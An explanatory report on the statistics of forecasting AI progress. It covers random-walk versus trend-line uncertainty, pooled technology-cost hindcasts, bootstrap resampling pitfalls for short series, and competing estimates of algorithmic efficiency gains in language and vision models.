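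For US output per person from 1947 to 2014, values of d from −0.4 to 0.2 all fitted reasonably well. The 90% interval for average growth over the next 25 years was 0.7% to 3.0% a year after averaging and −0.3% to 3.0% after widening. The choice mattered more for inflation. Assuming d = 0 gave an interval of 1.4% to 5.7%, while the widened interval was −2.6% to 6.8%.

Averaging still requires judgment, because the forecaster has to decide before seeing the data how plausible each degree of persistence is. Koop, Osiewalski and Steel, in *Bayesian Long-Run Prediction in Time Series Models*, show that differences in these starting assumptions can barely change the estimates yet have a large effect on the predictions. Data from related series can reduce the uncertainty. Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, pooled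 more than a century of data on many countries and got narrower intervals than single-country data gave, although their 100-year forecasts remained very uncertain.

### AI series

AI series are much shorter than these. Müller and Watson had 65 years of quarterly data and relied on a large-sample approximation, while Kwa and colleagues had 12 leading models over six years. A unit-root test on 12 points would have little power, and a change of pace, such as the faster growth in time horizons since 2023, could bias it in the way Perron described.

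AI developers also release models at irregular times. A random walk can handle this if the variance of each shock is proportional to the time between the two measurements. The m in the error formula then becomes the length of the record in years, and extra measurements within the same period don't improve the growth estimate. Monthly data over the same 11 years would give a better estimate of K, but would narrow the ten-year interval only from ±3.9 to about ±3.5. Monthly data help far more when the model is a straight line with independent errors.

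Measurement errors complicate the estimate of K because they fade even if real shocks accumulate. If every yearly point had an independent error as large as METR's for Claude Opus 4.5, about 0.27 orders of magnitude, each yearly change would contain two such errors, one from its start and one from its end. With K at 0.4, these errors would account for about nine tenths of the variance in yearly changes. The real shocks would then have a standard deviation of only 0.12, and the ten-year interval for the true level would be less than half as wide as ±3.9.

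Many AI trends include only models that set a record when they appeared. Such a series can't fall, whereas a random walk with a drift of 0.6 and a K of 0.4 falls in about one year in fifteen. Selecting records also makes measurement errors last. A model that scores too high by luck enters the series and keeps out later models that score slightly lower, while a model that scores too low by luck may never enter. The latest record is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and a random-walk forecast carries that error into every future year.

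### The effect on an input distribution

In the 12-point example, assuming that shocks accumulate rather than fade raises the standard error of the growth rate from 0.033 to 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. For a forecasting model that draws one lasting growth rate per run, this widens the 95% range of doubling times from 5.4–6.9 months to 4.2–10.9 months.

Even the wider distribution leaves out future shocks. If shocks accumulate, the difference between average growth over the next τ years and the estimate has a standard deviation of K·√(1/τ + 1/m), which is 0.31 for two years and 0.17 for ten, so no single distribution of growth rates is right for both horizons. A Monte Carlo model can handle this by drawing a growth rate once per run and then a new shock for each simulated year.

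The effect on dates is even larger. For a threshold that the fitted line reaches in ten years, the straight-line interval was 8.2 to 12.2 years. If the latest measurement is on the line, the edges of the random walk's 95% band reach that threshold after 5.7 and 22 years.

A forecaster who cannot tell which model is right can pick one at random for each simulation run. If both models are equally likely to be picked and have the same central forecast, the ten-year interval is ±3.2. This is much closer to the random walk's ±3.9 than to the trend line's ±1.48, because the random walk's wider distribution produces nearly all the extreme outcomes. Even a one-in-five chance of picking the random walk, in which shocks accumulate, widens the interval from ±1.48 to about ±2.3.

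## Hindcasts: how well past trends predicted later technology costs

Forecasters can tell whether shocks fade or accumulate by pooling many short records, but not from a single 12-point record. A hindcast is a forecast made using only the data available at some past date, then compared with what followed. Farmer and Lafond, whose error formula appears in the previous section, made thousands of hindcasts of technology costs. Each used six years of data, about the length of Kwa and colleagues' time-horizon record.

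### Thousands of forecasts from 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar modules to beer and aluminium. Most of the data came from a collection at the Santa Fe Institute. They kept the 53 technologies with a statistically significant improvement, using a one-sided test at the 10% level. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, which had no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

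Farmer and Lafond estimated the growth rate and K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, from the five yearly changes in six years of data. They then made a random-walk forecast for every later year in the record, moved the six-year window forward by a year, and repeated the procedure until they reached the end of the data. This produced 8,212 forecasts. The main results use the 6,391 with horizons of 20 years or less.

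K, the size of a technology's usual yearly shock, is about 0.36 orders of magnitude for DNA sequencing but only 0.01 for milk. To make forecast errors comparable, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by the K estimated from the same six years. An error of 3 then means three times K for any technology, so errors from all 53 technologies can be pooled.

### How large the errors were

The pooled errors suggest that cost shocks accumulate. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the random-walk formula predicts, and forecasts that started from the latest observation were on average more accurate than forecasts from a fitted line, especially at short horizons.

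The simplest random walk, with independent yearly shocks, still underestimated forecast errors. The observed mean squared errors were about twice as large as it implied, and 95% intervals built from it using six years of data would have contained only about 88% of outcomes.

Farmer and Lafond closed the gap with θ, the parameter that links the shocks of neighbouring years. At the best-fitting value of 0.63, the typical error is nearly seven times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead, and about 12 times as large 20 years ahead. The observed errors followed this pattern closely. Errors at one and two years were somewhat larger than the model predicted, but within the range that chance would produce.

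The errors also came close to the Student t distribution that the theory predicts. To test the fit, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 copies of their dataset. With θ at 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the copies deviated further from the t distribution than the real data did, depending on the distance measure. With θ at 0.25, about 1% or fewer did.

The forecasts had no statistically detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

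### What the errors contain about trend breaks

Farmer and Lafond did not model trend breaks, but they report several clear examples in their data. A break after a forecast date made the forecast worse, and they pooled that forecast's error with the others. The pooled distribution therefore reflects the kinds and frequency of breaks in these technologies. They conclude that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting impossible.

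Two further results suggest that growth rates did not wander a great deal. Forecast errors did not grow faster with the horizon than the formula allows, as they could have if the rates had wandered that much. Errors also fell as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window of past data from four yearly changes to 16, whereas wandering rates would have made old data misleading and short windows more accurate.

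Six-year windows are still a weak test for moderate breaks in a trend, because five yearly changes give an imprecise estimate of the growth rate. For transistors, if the growth rate permanently changed by a fifth on the day of the forecast, this would add only about as much squared error as the imprecise estimate already does.

The θ of 0.63 needed to match the forecast errors may also include an allowance for breaks, fitted to this set of technologies. Estimates from the individual technologies average only 0.25. Farmer and Lafond suggest that poor estimates from short series could explain the difference, but changes in growth rates could too, since they enlarge forecast errors without making neighbouring years look strongly correlated. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) later studied 51 of these technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found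 that the best-fitting correlation varied with the length of the window and the longest horizon. They took this as a sign that the process was changing over time or that the model was wrong in some other way.

### Whose errors are in the pool

The number of forecasts from a technology rises roughly with the square of the length of its record, so the 79-year series for US milk supplies 2,701 of the 8,212 forecasts, about a third. The number of forecasts also falls quickly as the horizon lengthens. The record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list allow 278 forecasts ten years ahead, from 26 technologies, and 121 forecasts twenty years ahead, from nine technologies. Milk accounts for 54 of those 121.

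Many of these forecasts overlap. A forecast made in 1980 for 1990 and one made in 1981 for 1991 cover mostly the same years, so one unusual decade can produce a run of similar errors. The simulated datasets had the same overlaps, so the significance tests allow for them. In one check, Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight, and in another they removed a random half of the technologies 10,000 times. Neither check changed the overall pattern, but the 6,391 forecasts still contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would.

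Selection bias is harder to correct. Farmer and Lafond applied their test for improvement to each technology's whole record, including the years they were forecasting. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled could fail the test, which would remove its large forecast errors from the results. A forecaster who picks an AI trend today because it has risen steadily can't exclude it for stalling later.

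Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Those series end just before the 1973 oil shock, which Perron treated as a break in the trend of US output. Many of the chemicals are made from oil, so a few more years of data would probably have added some large forecast errors.

Nearly all the series measure the cost of a unit, such as a kilogram of plastic or a watt of solar capacity. Even these units can change in quality. Television sets improved greatly while their prices fell, and a price series does not measure that improvement. Farmer and Lafond expect that better data would reduce the errors. Measures of AI ability have no comparable fixed unit, and researchers replace the tests as models master them.

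### Time trends and production trends

Forecasts based on the cause of progress might be more accurate than forecasts based on the date. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law relates cost to annual production, which represents economies of scale. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year lag and two laws that combine these predictors.

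Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. A model combining time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. The choice among the remaining laws mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. That variation is a reason to scale errors by each technology's own K before pooling them.

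Moore's and Wright's laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production rises by a steady percentage each year, a fixed cost reduction per doubling is also a fixed reduction per year, so the two laws fit past data equally well. Lafond and colleagues gave Wright's law an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly, but its forecasts were only slightly better than those based on time alone. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

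AI has the same ambiguity. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that time horizons and training computation both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and that computation may not sustain its rate through 2030. A trend against time and a trend against computation fit such a record about equally well, but they give different forecasts if growth in computation slows. The technology hindcasts contain little evidence about this case, because annual production rarely fell much in the data that Nagy and colleagues used.

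*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this group's work on such models. The group's later paper, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), presents a tested method for forecasting the spread of any technology that follows an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off. Its 90% interval for the world's solar electricity in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold range.

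### Intervals built from a single series

Most forecasters set the width of a forecast interval from the residuals, the gaps between the fitted model and the data used to fit it. Statisticians have repeatedly found such intervals too narrow. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, checked them on the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods. For most series, horizons and methods, about the expected share of past observations fell outside the intervals, but a much larger share of later ones did. Makridakis and Winkler (1989), in *Sampling Distributions of Post-Sample Forecasting Errors*, likewise found large differences between residuals and actual forecast errors.

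*A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (Gardner, 1988) reports the actual coverage of prediction intervals for 111 of the M-competition series. Gardner measured the spread of residuals separately for each horizon and built two kinds of 95% interval. One assumes normally distributed errors and extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. The other uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and extends 4.47 standard errors on each side, making it 2.3 times as wide.

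| Series | Forecasts | Coverage of normal 95% intervals | Coverage of Chebyshev 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 111 | 1,528 | 79.1% | 95.8% |
| 20 yearly series | 120 | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| 17 series with fewer than 20 fitted points | 110 | 57.3% | 82.7% |

The last row is closest to AI forecasting, where many trends have fewer than 20 points. Normal intervals missed more than two outcomes in five, and even the much wider ones missed about one in six. The row contains only 17 series, so the exact percentages are uncertain. R-bloggers reports coverage of 71% to 87% for another family of models, which is better than Gardner's result for short series but still well below 95%.

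Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, also concludes that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice. His later review gives several reasons. One is that analysts often choose a model because it fits the data well and then judge its accuracy on the same data, which makes it look more accurate than it is. In one of Chatfield's examples, neural networks forecasting airline data had errors about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them, and the ratio was higher for more complicated networks. Another reason is that the process generating the data can change after the forecast is made.

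Using real forecast errors avoids the first problem. Chatfield describes a 1971 proposal to fit a model to the first part of a series, forecast the rest, and base the prediction interval on the errors. An AI trend with six years of data is too short for this, but the errors can come from the other technologies in Farmer and Lafond's pool instead.

### Giving an AI trend a pooled width

Suppose a forecaster wants an interval for the growth of the time horizon over the next five years. The fitted rate of 0.53 orders of magnitude a year gives a central forecast of 2.65 orders of magnitude, or about 450-fold growth. The sampling error of the slope gives an uncertainty of only about ±0.5 orders of magnitude.

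To apply the pooled errors to an AI trend, the forecaster multiplies the distribution of five-year errors, measured in multiples of K, by a value of K for that trend. With six years of past changes and θ at 0.63, the standard deviation of the five-year error is 3.9 times K.

K is the difficult parameter to estimate. With six yearly changes, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The forecaster can also estimate K from data on other technologies. At a growth rate of 0.53, Farmer and Lafond's two curves relating K to the speed of improvement give K values of 0.25 and 0.41. The table compares the resulting 95% intervals, in orders of magnitude.

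| Years ahead | Sampling error of the slope | Pooled errors, K = 0.25 | Pooled errors, K = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.1 | ±0.5 | ±0.9 |
| 2 | ±0.2 | ±1.0 | ±1.6 |
| 5 | ±0.5 | ±1.9 | ±3.1 |

With K at 0.25, growth over five years could range from about fivefold to about 40,000-fold. With K at 0.41, the interval includes a decline, which is impossible for a series of records, so a forecaster would have to cut off the lower end.

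A Monte Carlo model that uses one average growth rate for the five years can divide these errors by five. The input distribution then has a standard deviation of 0.20 orders of magnitude a year for the smaller K, compared with 0.05 from sampling error alone.

The forecaster can also draw real errors from the hindcasts. Each run would pick a technology at random, then one of its forecast dates, and use the scaled errors from that forecast. Picking the technology first keeps milk from dominating the errors at long horizons. If the model follows progress year by year, each run should use the whole sequence of errors from one forecast. A break in that technology's history then affects every later year of the run, as a break in AI progress would.

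### Does AI belong with these technologies?

One argument for including AI in the pool is that the pool is already varied. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improve faster than others but follow the same kind of curve. After scaling by K, one distribution described the errors for products as different as DNA sequencing and beer. A forecaster who doesn't use the pool also needs another way to estimate how often trends break, and a six-year record with one break or none is hardly enough.

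The argument is strongest for AI hardware because the pool of technologies includes transistors, memory chips and hard disks. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, close to the rate at which DRAM became cheaper (0.19).

Algorithms and abilities fit the pool of past technologies less well. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), the efficiency of language models rises by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, or 0.40 to 0.45 orders of magnitude. The fastest technology in the pool, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, and the typical one by about 0.03. Spending on AI training has also grown at a rate that cannot continue indefinitely, whereas the pool has few cases in which production stopped growing. Finally, AI systems do some of the research that improves AI, a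 feedback that Tadepalli modelled and that technologies such as polystyrene lack.

Forecast errors would probably be larger than those in the pool if spending slowed, leaving AI ability below the forecast, or if AI sped up research, pushing it above. The pool also excludes stalled technologies, which makes it look more predictable than technology in general. These are reasons to treat the pooled width as a minimum for trends in AI ability. The main reason to use a narrower width would be evidence that K is well below 0.25 for the trend in question, which a few more years of data could provide. INET Oxford, where Lafond and Farmer work, plans to extend its forecasting research to the spread and performance of AI, which would give forecasters a pool that includes errors in forecasts of AI.

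## Estimating trend uncertainty by resampling the data

The formulas for the 12-point example give the sampling error of a straight-line fit. Researchers often fit AI trends with more complicated models that have no simple error formula, so they estimate the sampling error with the bootstrap instead. They refit the model to many resampled versions of the data, and a forecaster can draw from the resulting growth rates. The spread of these rates depends on which parts of the data the researchers resample.

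### The algorithm

For a dataset of n points, the basic procedure is:

1. Draw n points at random from the dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some points will appear several times in this resample and others not at all.
2. Fit the model to the resample.
3. Store the fitted growth rate.
4. Repeat the first three steps thousands of times.

The standard deviation of the stored values estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a percentile interval. A forecaster can also use the stored values directly as the input distribution by picking one at random for each run of a Monte Carlo model.

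Ideally, researchers would collect many datasets covering the same period and see how much the growth rate varied between them. They have only one dataset, so they treat it as an estimate of the population it came from and draw resamples from it. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, stresses that the estimates from the resamples centre on the original estimate, not the true value. Drawing more resamples therefore doesn't improve the original estimate.

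### Ratios of fitted parameters

The bootstrap is most useful when the growth rate is a combination of several fitted parameters. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a model in which a language model's prediction error depends on its size, its training data and its publication year. One of their doubling times, for how efficiently language models use their parameters, is

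T = 0.693 · α_param / α_year,

where α_param measures how fast the error falls as models get larger, and α_year how fast it falls from year to year at a fixed size. A similar ratio applies to training data, and the doubling time for computation combines the two. With the bootstrap, researchers simply calculate the doubling time from each refit.

Forecasters should store the whole set of parameters from each refit, just as they should draw a line's slope and starting level together, because the errors in the parameters can be correlated. If two parameters each have a standard error of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their ratio has a standard error of about 13%. A forecaster who draws the two separately gets about 28%.

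The bootstrap does not remove the problem of denominators close to zero. When Ho and colleagues left out transformers, the design behind most recent language models, their central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Read literally, this range includes a doubling time of zero, which is infinitely fast growth, but excludes one of 60 months, which is slow growth. Sorting the refits by growth rate instead of doubling time avoids this problem.

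### What to redraw

Redrawing single points treats both the dates and the values as random. The main alternative is to redraw residuals. The researcher fits the line once, keeps every date, and adds a randomly chosen residual to each fitted value. Like the standard-error formula for a line, this method treats the dates as fixed. It assumes the scatter is the same throughout the record. If early measurements are noisier, Hesterberg suggests drawing each residual from points with similar dates or predicted values.

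Both schemes assume the points are independent, but models from the same paper usually share training data, code and test conditions, so their errors tend to be similar. Resampling whole clusters of points, such as all those from one paper, addresses this. Ho and colleagues did so in a check on their main estimate.

A small invented dataset shows the difference. Six papers, published one a year, each report three models. The papers' average efficiencies, in orders of magnitude, are 0.5, 0.6, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.7. Within each paper, one model is at the average, one is 0.1 above it and one is 0.1 below. The fitted line rises by 0.4 a year.

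| Method | 95% interval for the growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the 18 residuals separately | 0.33–0.47 | 7.6–11 months |
| Redraw each paper's three residuals together | 0.28–0.52 | 7.0–12.9 months |
| Standard formula, using the six paper averages | 0.19–0.61 | 5.9–19 months |

Ignoring the clusters makes the bootstrap interval about 40% narrower. If each paper had reported ten models with the same spread, redrawing residuals separately would give an interval of 0.36 to 0.44, even though the number of papers and nearly all the information about the trend would be the same. The standard formula gives a wider interval than either bootstrap because it accounts for there being only six independent papers.

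If the data points depend on one another over time, resampling should draw blocks of neighbouring points. A block preserves the dependence between points inside it but breaks it at the edges, so blocks must be long compared with the time a shock takes to fade. With 12 yearly points and three-year blocks, each resample has only four blocks.

If shocks never fade, no block of levels is long enough, and the researcher should redraw yearly changes instead. Take a 12-point random walk in which the yearly changes and the residuals around a fitted line both have a standard deviation of 0.4. Redrawing residuals gives a standard error of 0.03 for the growth rate, while redrawing yearly changes gives 0.115. Choosing a resampling scheme therefore means assuming either that shocks fade or that they accumulate.

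Chance can affect a dataset at several levels. Kwa and colleagues resampled families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. This nested resampling measures how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. It keeps the list of AI models fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that developers could have released different models in the same years.

### Where the bootstrap fails on AI trends

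With few points, the stored growth rates are too close together. A fitted line follows some of the noise, so the residuals are smaller than the true errors. Hesterberg gives the shrinkage factor as √((n − p)/n), where n is the number of points and p is the number of fitted parameters. The percentile interval, unlike one based on Student's t distribution, also doesn't account for estimating the scatter from a small sample. In the original 12-point example, redrawing residuals gives about 0.54 to 0.66 instead of 0.53 to 0.67, and the nominal 95% interval contains the true growth rate about 90% of the time. With five points, it gives 0.41 to 0.79 instead of 0.20 to 1.00, and the coverage falls to about 77%.

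Hesterberg corrects the interval by using more extreme percentiles. Adapted to the 12-point line, the correction replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 0.7th and 99.3rd. A forecaster who draws from the stored values can get the same interval by multiplying each value's distance from the original estimate by 1.25.

A single early or late model can dominate the result. Suppose a record has one model from year 0 and 11 more spread evenly between years 4 and 6. When researchers redraw points, the early model is missing from 35% of resamples, and the slope fitted to the other 11 has a standard error two and a half times that of the slope fitted to all 12. The stored values are then a mixture of two very different distributions. Redrawing residuals avoids the mixture, but the early model pulls the line so strongly that only about 15% of an error in its measurement appears as distance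 from the line. The data therefore contain little evidence of how noisy that measurement is.

Series of record-setters cause a different failure. According to Hesterberg, the bootstrap does not work for the maximum of a sample, because no resample can contain a value above the highest one observed. If researchers resample from all models and then pick out the record-setters again, the record at every date can only match or fall below the observed one. A model that set a record by luck also appears in about 63% of the resamples, and in those the later models that failed to beat it are still excluded. Resampling only the original record-setters avoids the downward shift but ignores any part luck played in their selection.

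Too few refits leave the tails poorly estimated. With 100 refits, the number Ho and colleagues used, each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three values, and there is an 8% chance that no refit falls below the true 2.5th percentile. Hesterberg calculates that about 15,000 refits are needed for a 95% probability that the share beyond each end is between 2.25% and 2.75%. Running a Monte Carlo model 200,000 times on 100 stored growth rates doesn't help, because it uses each rate about 2,000 times. Extra refits are quick for a straight line but can be slow for a complicated model.

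### Coverage in simulations

In a simulation, researchers choose the true value, so they can count how often an interval contains it. For most sample sizes, Hesterberg simulated 10,000 samples and bootstrapped each one 10,000 times to get intervals for an average. For moderately skewed data, the percentile interval needed 2,383 independent points before its miss rate on each side was within 0.25 percentage points of the intended 2.5%. The bootstrap t interval, which divides each refit's error by that refit's own standard error, needed only 101.

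Dependent data also require long series. Shao (2010), in *A self-normalized approach to confidence interval construction in time series*, simulated series of 150 and 600 points in which neighbouring points were related. Shao built the intervals without the bootstrap. They contained the true median less often than the stated level at both lengths, although coverage was fairly close to that level with 600 points.

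A longer series helps to the extent that it raises the effective sample size, which is the number of independent points that would hold the same information. *Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) reports that the block bootstrap reaches its stated coverage only when this number is large, because time-series bootstraps tend to understate the dependence in small samples. If half of each year's departure from the trend carries over to the next year, 12 yearly points hold about as much information about an average as four independent ones. For some quantities, coverage can be inaccurate even with long series. *Improving Coverage Accuracy of Block Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (2008) tested series of 500 and 1,000 points and found noticeable errors in the coverage of bounds for the variance. Bootstrapping each resample a second time to recalibrate the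 bounds reduced these errors.

Those studies mostly concern averages and variances. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026) simulated a difference between two trends over 10 to 100 periods and calculated intervals with formulas instead of the bootstrap. The Newey-West method fits an ordinary line and then adjusts its standard error for dependence. Its intervals contained the true difference about 75% of the time when dependence was mild. When dependence was strong, this coverage fell from about 80% with 10 periods to about 50% with 100, so the intervals shrank faster than the errors. The Prais-Winsten method, which models the dependence while fitting the line, had coverage near 95% under mild dependence and near 90% under strong dependence. Modelling how shocks persist can therefore matter more for a slope than collecting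 a longer record.

Having few clusters is also a problem. In a simulation with 12 clusters in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023), intervals that allowed for the clusters had somewhat too little coverage. Intervals that ignored the clusters, or used clusters that were too small, mostly had far too little. According to the paper, the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps each cluster's residuals together and randomly flips their signs, should have come closer to 95% coverage. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) describe newer variants of this method that are more reliable when clusters differ greatly in size, as when one paper reports a single model and another reports 14.

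### Resampled pasts and simulated futures

Each resample redraws data points from the same historical period. A least-squares slope is a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of points, so resampling can never produce a growth rate outside the range of those slopes.

Suppose a quantity grew by exactly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year until year 8 of a 12-year record, and by 0.8 a year after that. A single line through all 12 points has a slope of 0.53, which was not the growth rate in any year. Resamples that include more late points give steeper slopes, so the break does widen the distribution, but nearly all the refitted slopes fall between about 0.45 and 0.6. A resample gives the current rate of 0.8 only if all 12 draws come from years 8 to 12, which happens about once in 36,500 resamples. No resample can give a rate of 0.2 or 1.2.

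The bootstrap also doesn't show when a straight line is the wrong model. Hesterberg fitted a line to clearly curved data, and the lines refitted to the resampled data were centred on the original line, as if it were correct.

Simulating the future is a separate step, because each run needs a new shock for every future year as well as a stored growth rate. In the random-walk version of the 12-point example, uncertainty about the growth rate accounts for 8% of the variance one year ahead and 48% ten years ahead. Projecting the stored growth rates without adding shocks omits the remaining variance.

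If the forecaster draws simulated shocks from the 11 in the past record, none can fall outside the range of those 11. Drawing from a fitted normal distribution allows larger shocks, but independent yearly shocks don't change the underlying growth rate. In the example with the break, drawing future yearly changes independently from the record would mix years of 0.4 and 0.8 growth at random. The average would be near 0.55, and the simulation would seldom produce a decade at either rate. To include a lasting change, the forecaster has to add one to the simulation or use whole sequences of errors from other technologies, as in Farmer and Lafond's pool.

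## Estimates of algorithmic and hardware progress, and how far they disagree

A bootstrap interval describes one dataset and one statistical model. Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress that use different data and models often fall outside each other's intervals. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year (0.48 to 1.78 orders of magnitude) for the fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability. At these rates, a thousandfold fall takes between 1.7 and 6.3 years.

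### A scaling law with the date added

Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate for language models in 2024. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants.

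Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data. A model from year Y performs as if it had N·exp(n·(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D·exp(d·(Y − Y₀)) units of text, where Y₀ is a reference year and n and d are the yearly rates of progress. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two rates add up, and effective compute doubles every

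T = 0.693 / (n + d) years.

Each rate is a yearly coefficient divided by a scaling coefficient. The central estimates give n = 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 and d = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90, so the doubling time for computation, T, is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The data hardly determine n and d separately, and neither yearly coefficient differs significantly from zero. But when a refit gives a high value for one coefficient, it tends to give a low value for the other, so T is much better determined than n or d.

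The researchers collected over 400 language models tested on three standard bodies of text, of which about 231 had all the information the formula needs. They kept at most three models per paper so that a few papers would not dominate. They compared about 90 specifications, combining 15 versions of the formula with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps coefficients small). They ranked the specifications by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing one.

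The preferred specification gave a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. A check that resampled whole papers, within which errors had a correlation of about 0.45, gave 8.1 months, with an interval of 2.9 to 13.8. Pooling the ten best specifications gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

The medians agree closely, but the pooled interval extends much further at the fast end. It covers growth rates from 0.21 to 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.25 to 0.80 for the preferred specification. A forecaster who uses only the preferred specification's interval excludes most of the very fast rates that other well-fitting specifications allow.

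The estimate also depends on how training data is defined. When Ho and colleagues counted repeated passes over the same text and dropped models with an unknown number of passes, the median fell to 3.5 months and the interval widened to 1.4 to 20.9. When they instead assumed a single pass for those models, the median was 9.1 months.

### Image recognition and the choice of threshold

Two earlier studies measured progress in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained 15 open-source models and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results, a method Ho and colleagues later adapted to language. They estimated that effective compute doubled every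 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that old designs run faster on modern software, so retraining them understates progress. The second is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, and progress is faster for harder targets. Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted model to calculate the halving time for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection.

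| Images classified correctly | Halving time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 0.68 |
| 88% | 0.67 | 5.4 |

The last row implies that the computation needed falls 250,000-fold every year. Early designs could have reached 88% only with an enormous amount of computation, if at all, so any later design that reaches it appears to need only a tiny fraction of that amount. The choice of threshold makes little difference up to 80%. AlexNet reached about 63%, where the fitted model gives a halving time of a little under 8 months, so the easy threshold cannot explain most of the gap with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

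### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues' trend implies that better algorithms reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. They cautioned that their data contain no direct example of a reduction even half that large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the figure by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

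They took a small transformer and swapped out its components one at a time. Most swaps changed the required computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut computation by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding innovations they had not tested brought the total reduction for small training runs to less than 100-fold. Spread over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, that is under 0.18 orders of magnitude a year.

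Most of the remaining gain appeared only in larger runs. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the computation typical of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers reduced the computation needed by a factor of 352. Rebalancing model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. With smaller improvements included, they account for a total factor of 3,360, or 0.32 orders of magnitude a year. These are long extrapolations, because their largest model had 29 million parameters.

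If gains grow with scale, a trend can show algorithmic progress in years without new algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that draws on these experiments, gives an example. Suppose developers switch from the LSTM to the transformer in 2018 and then only train larger models, and the transformer's advantage is ten times greater at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. Ho and colleagues' method would record about 0.14 orders of magnitude of progress a year over those seven years, even though the algorithms stayed the same.

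Ho and colleagues had tested for this effect using formulas in which the exponents α and β change over time, and these predicted models left out of the fit no better than their preferred formula. But computation and algorithms improved together in their data, which makes it hard to tell which of the two reduced the error. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this overlap could cut the estimated gain about tenfold. Spread over nine years, a tenfold cut lowers the yearly rate by only 0.11 orders of magnitude.

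Efficiency also varies between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain to algorithmic improvements that developers share, compared with nearly 5,000-fold growth in computation at the frontier. Technology specific to one developer changed the computation needed for a given ability by up to 61-fold. A trend line through the best models can therefore steepen just because a more efficient developer is added to the data.

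### Faster rates from recent models

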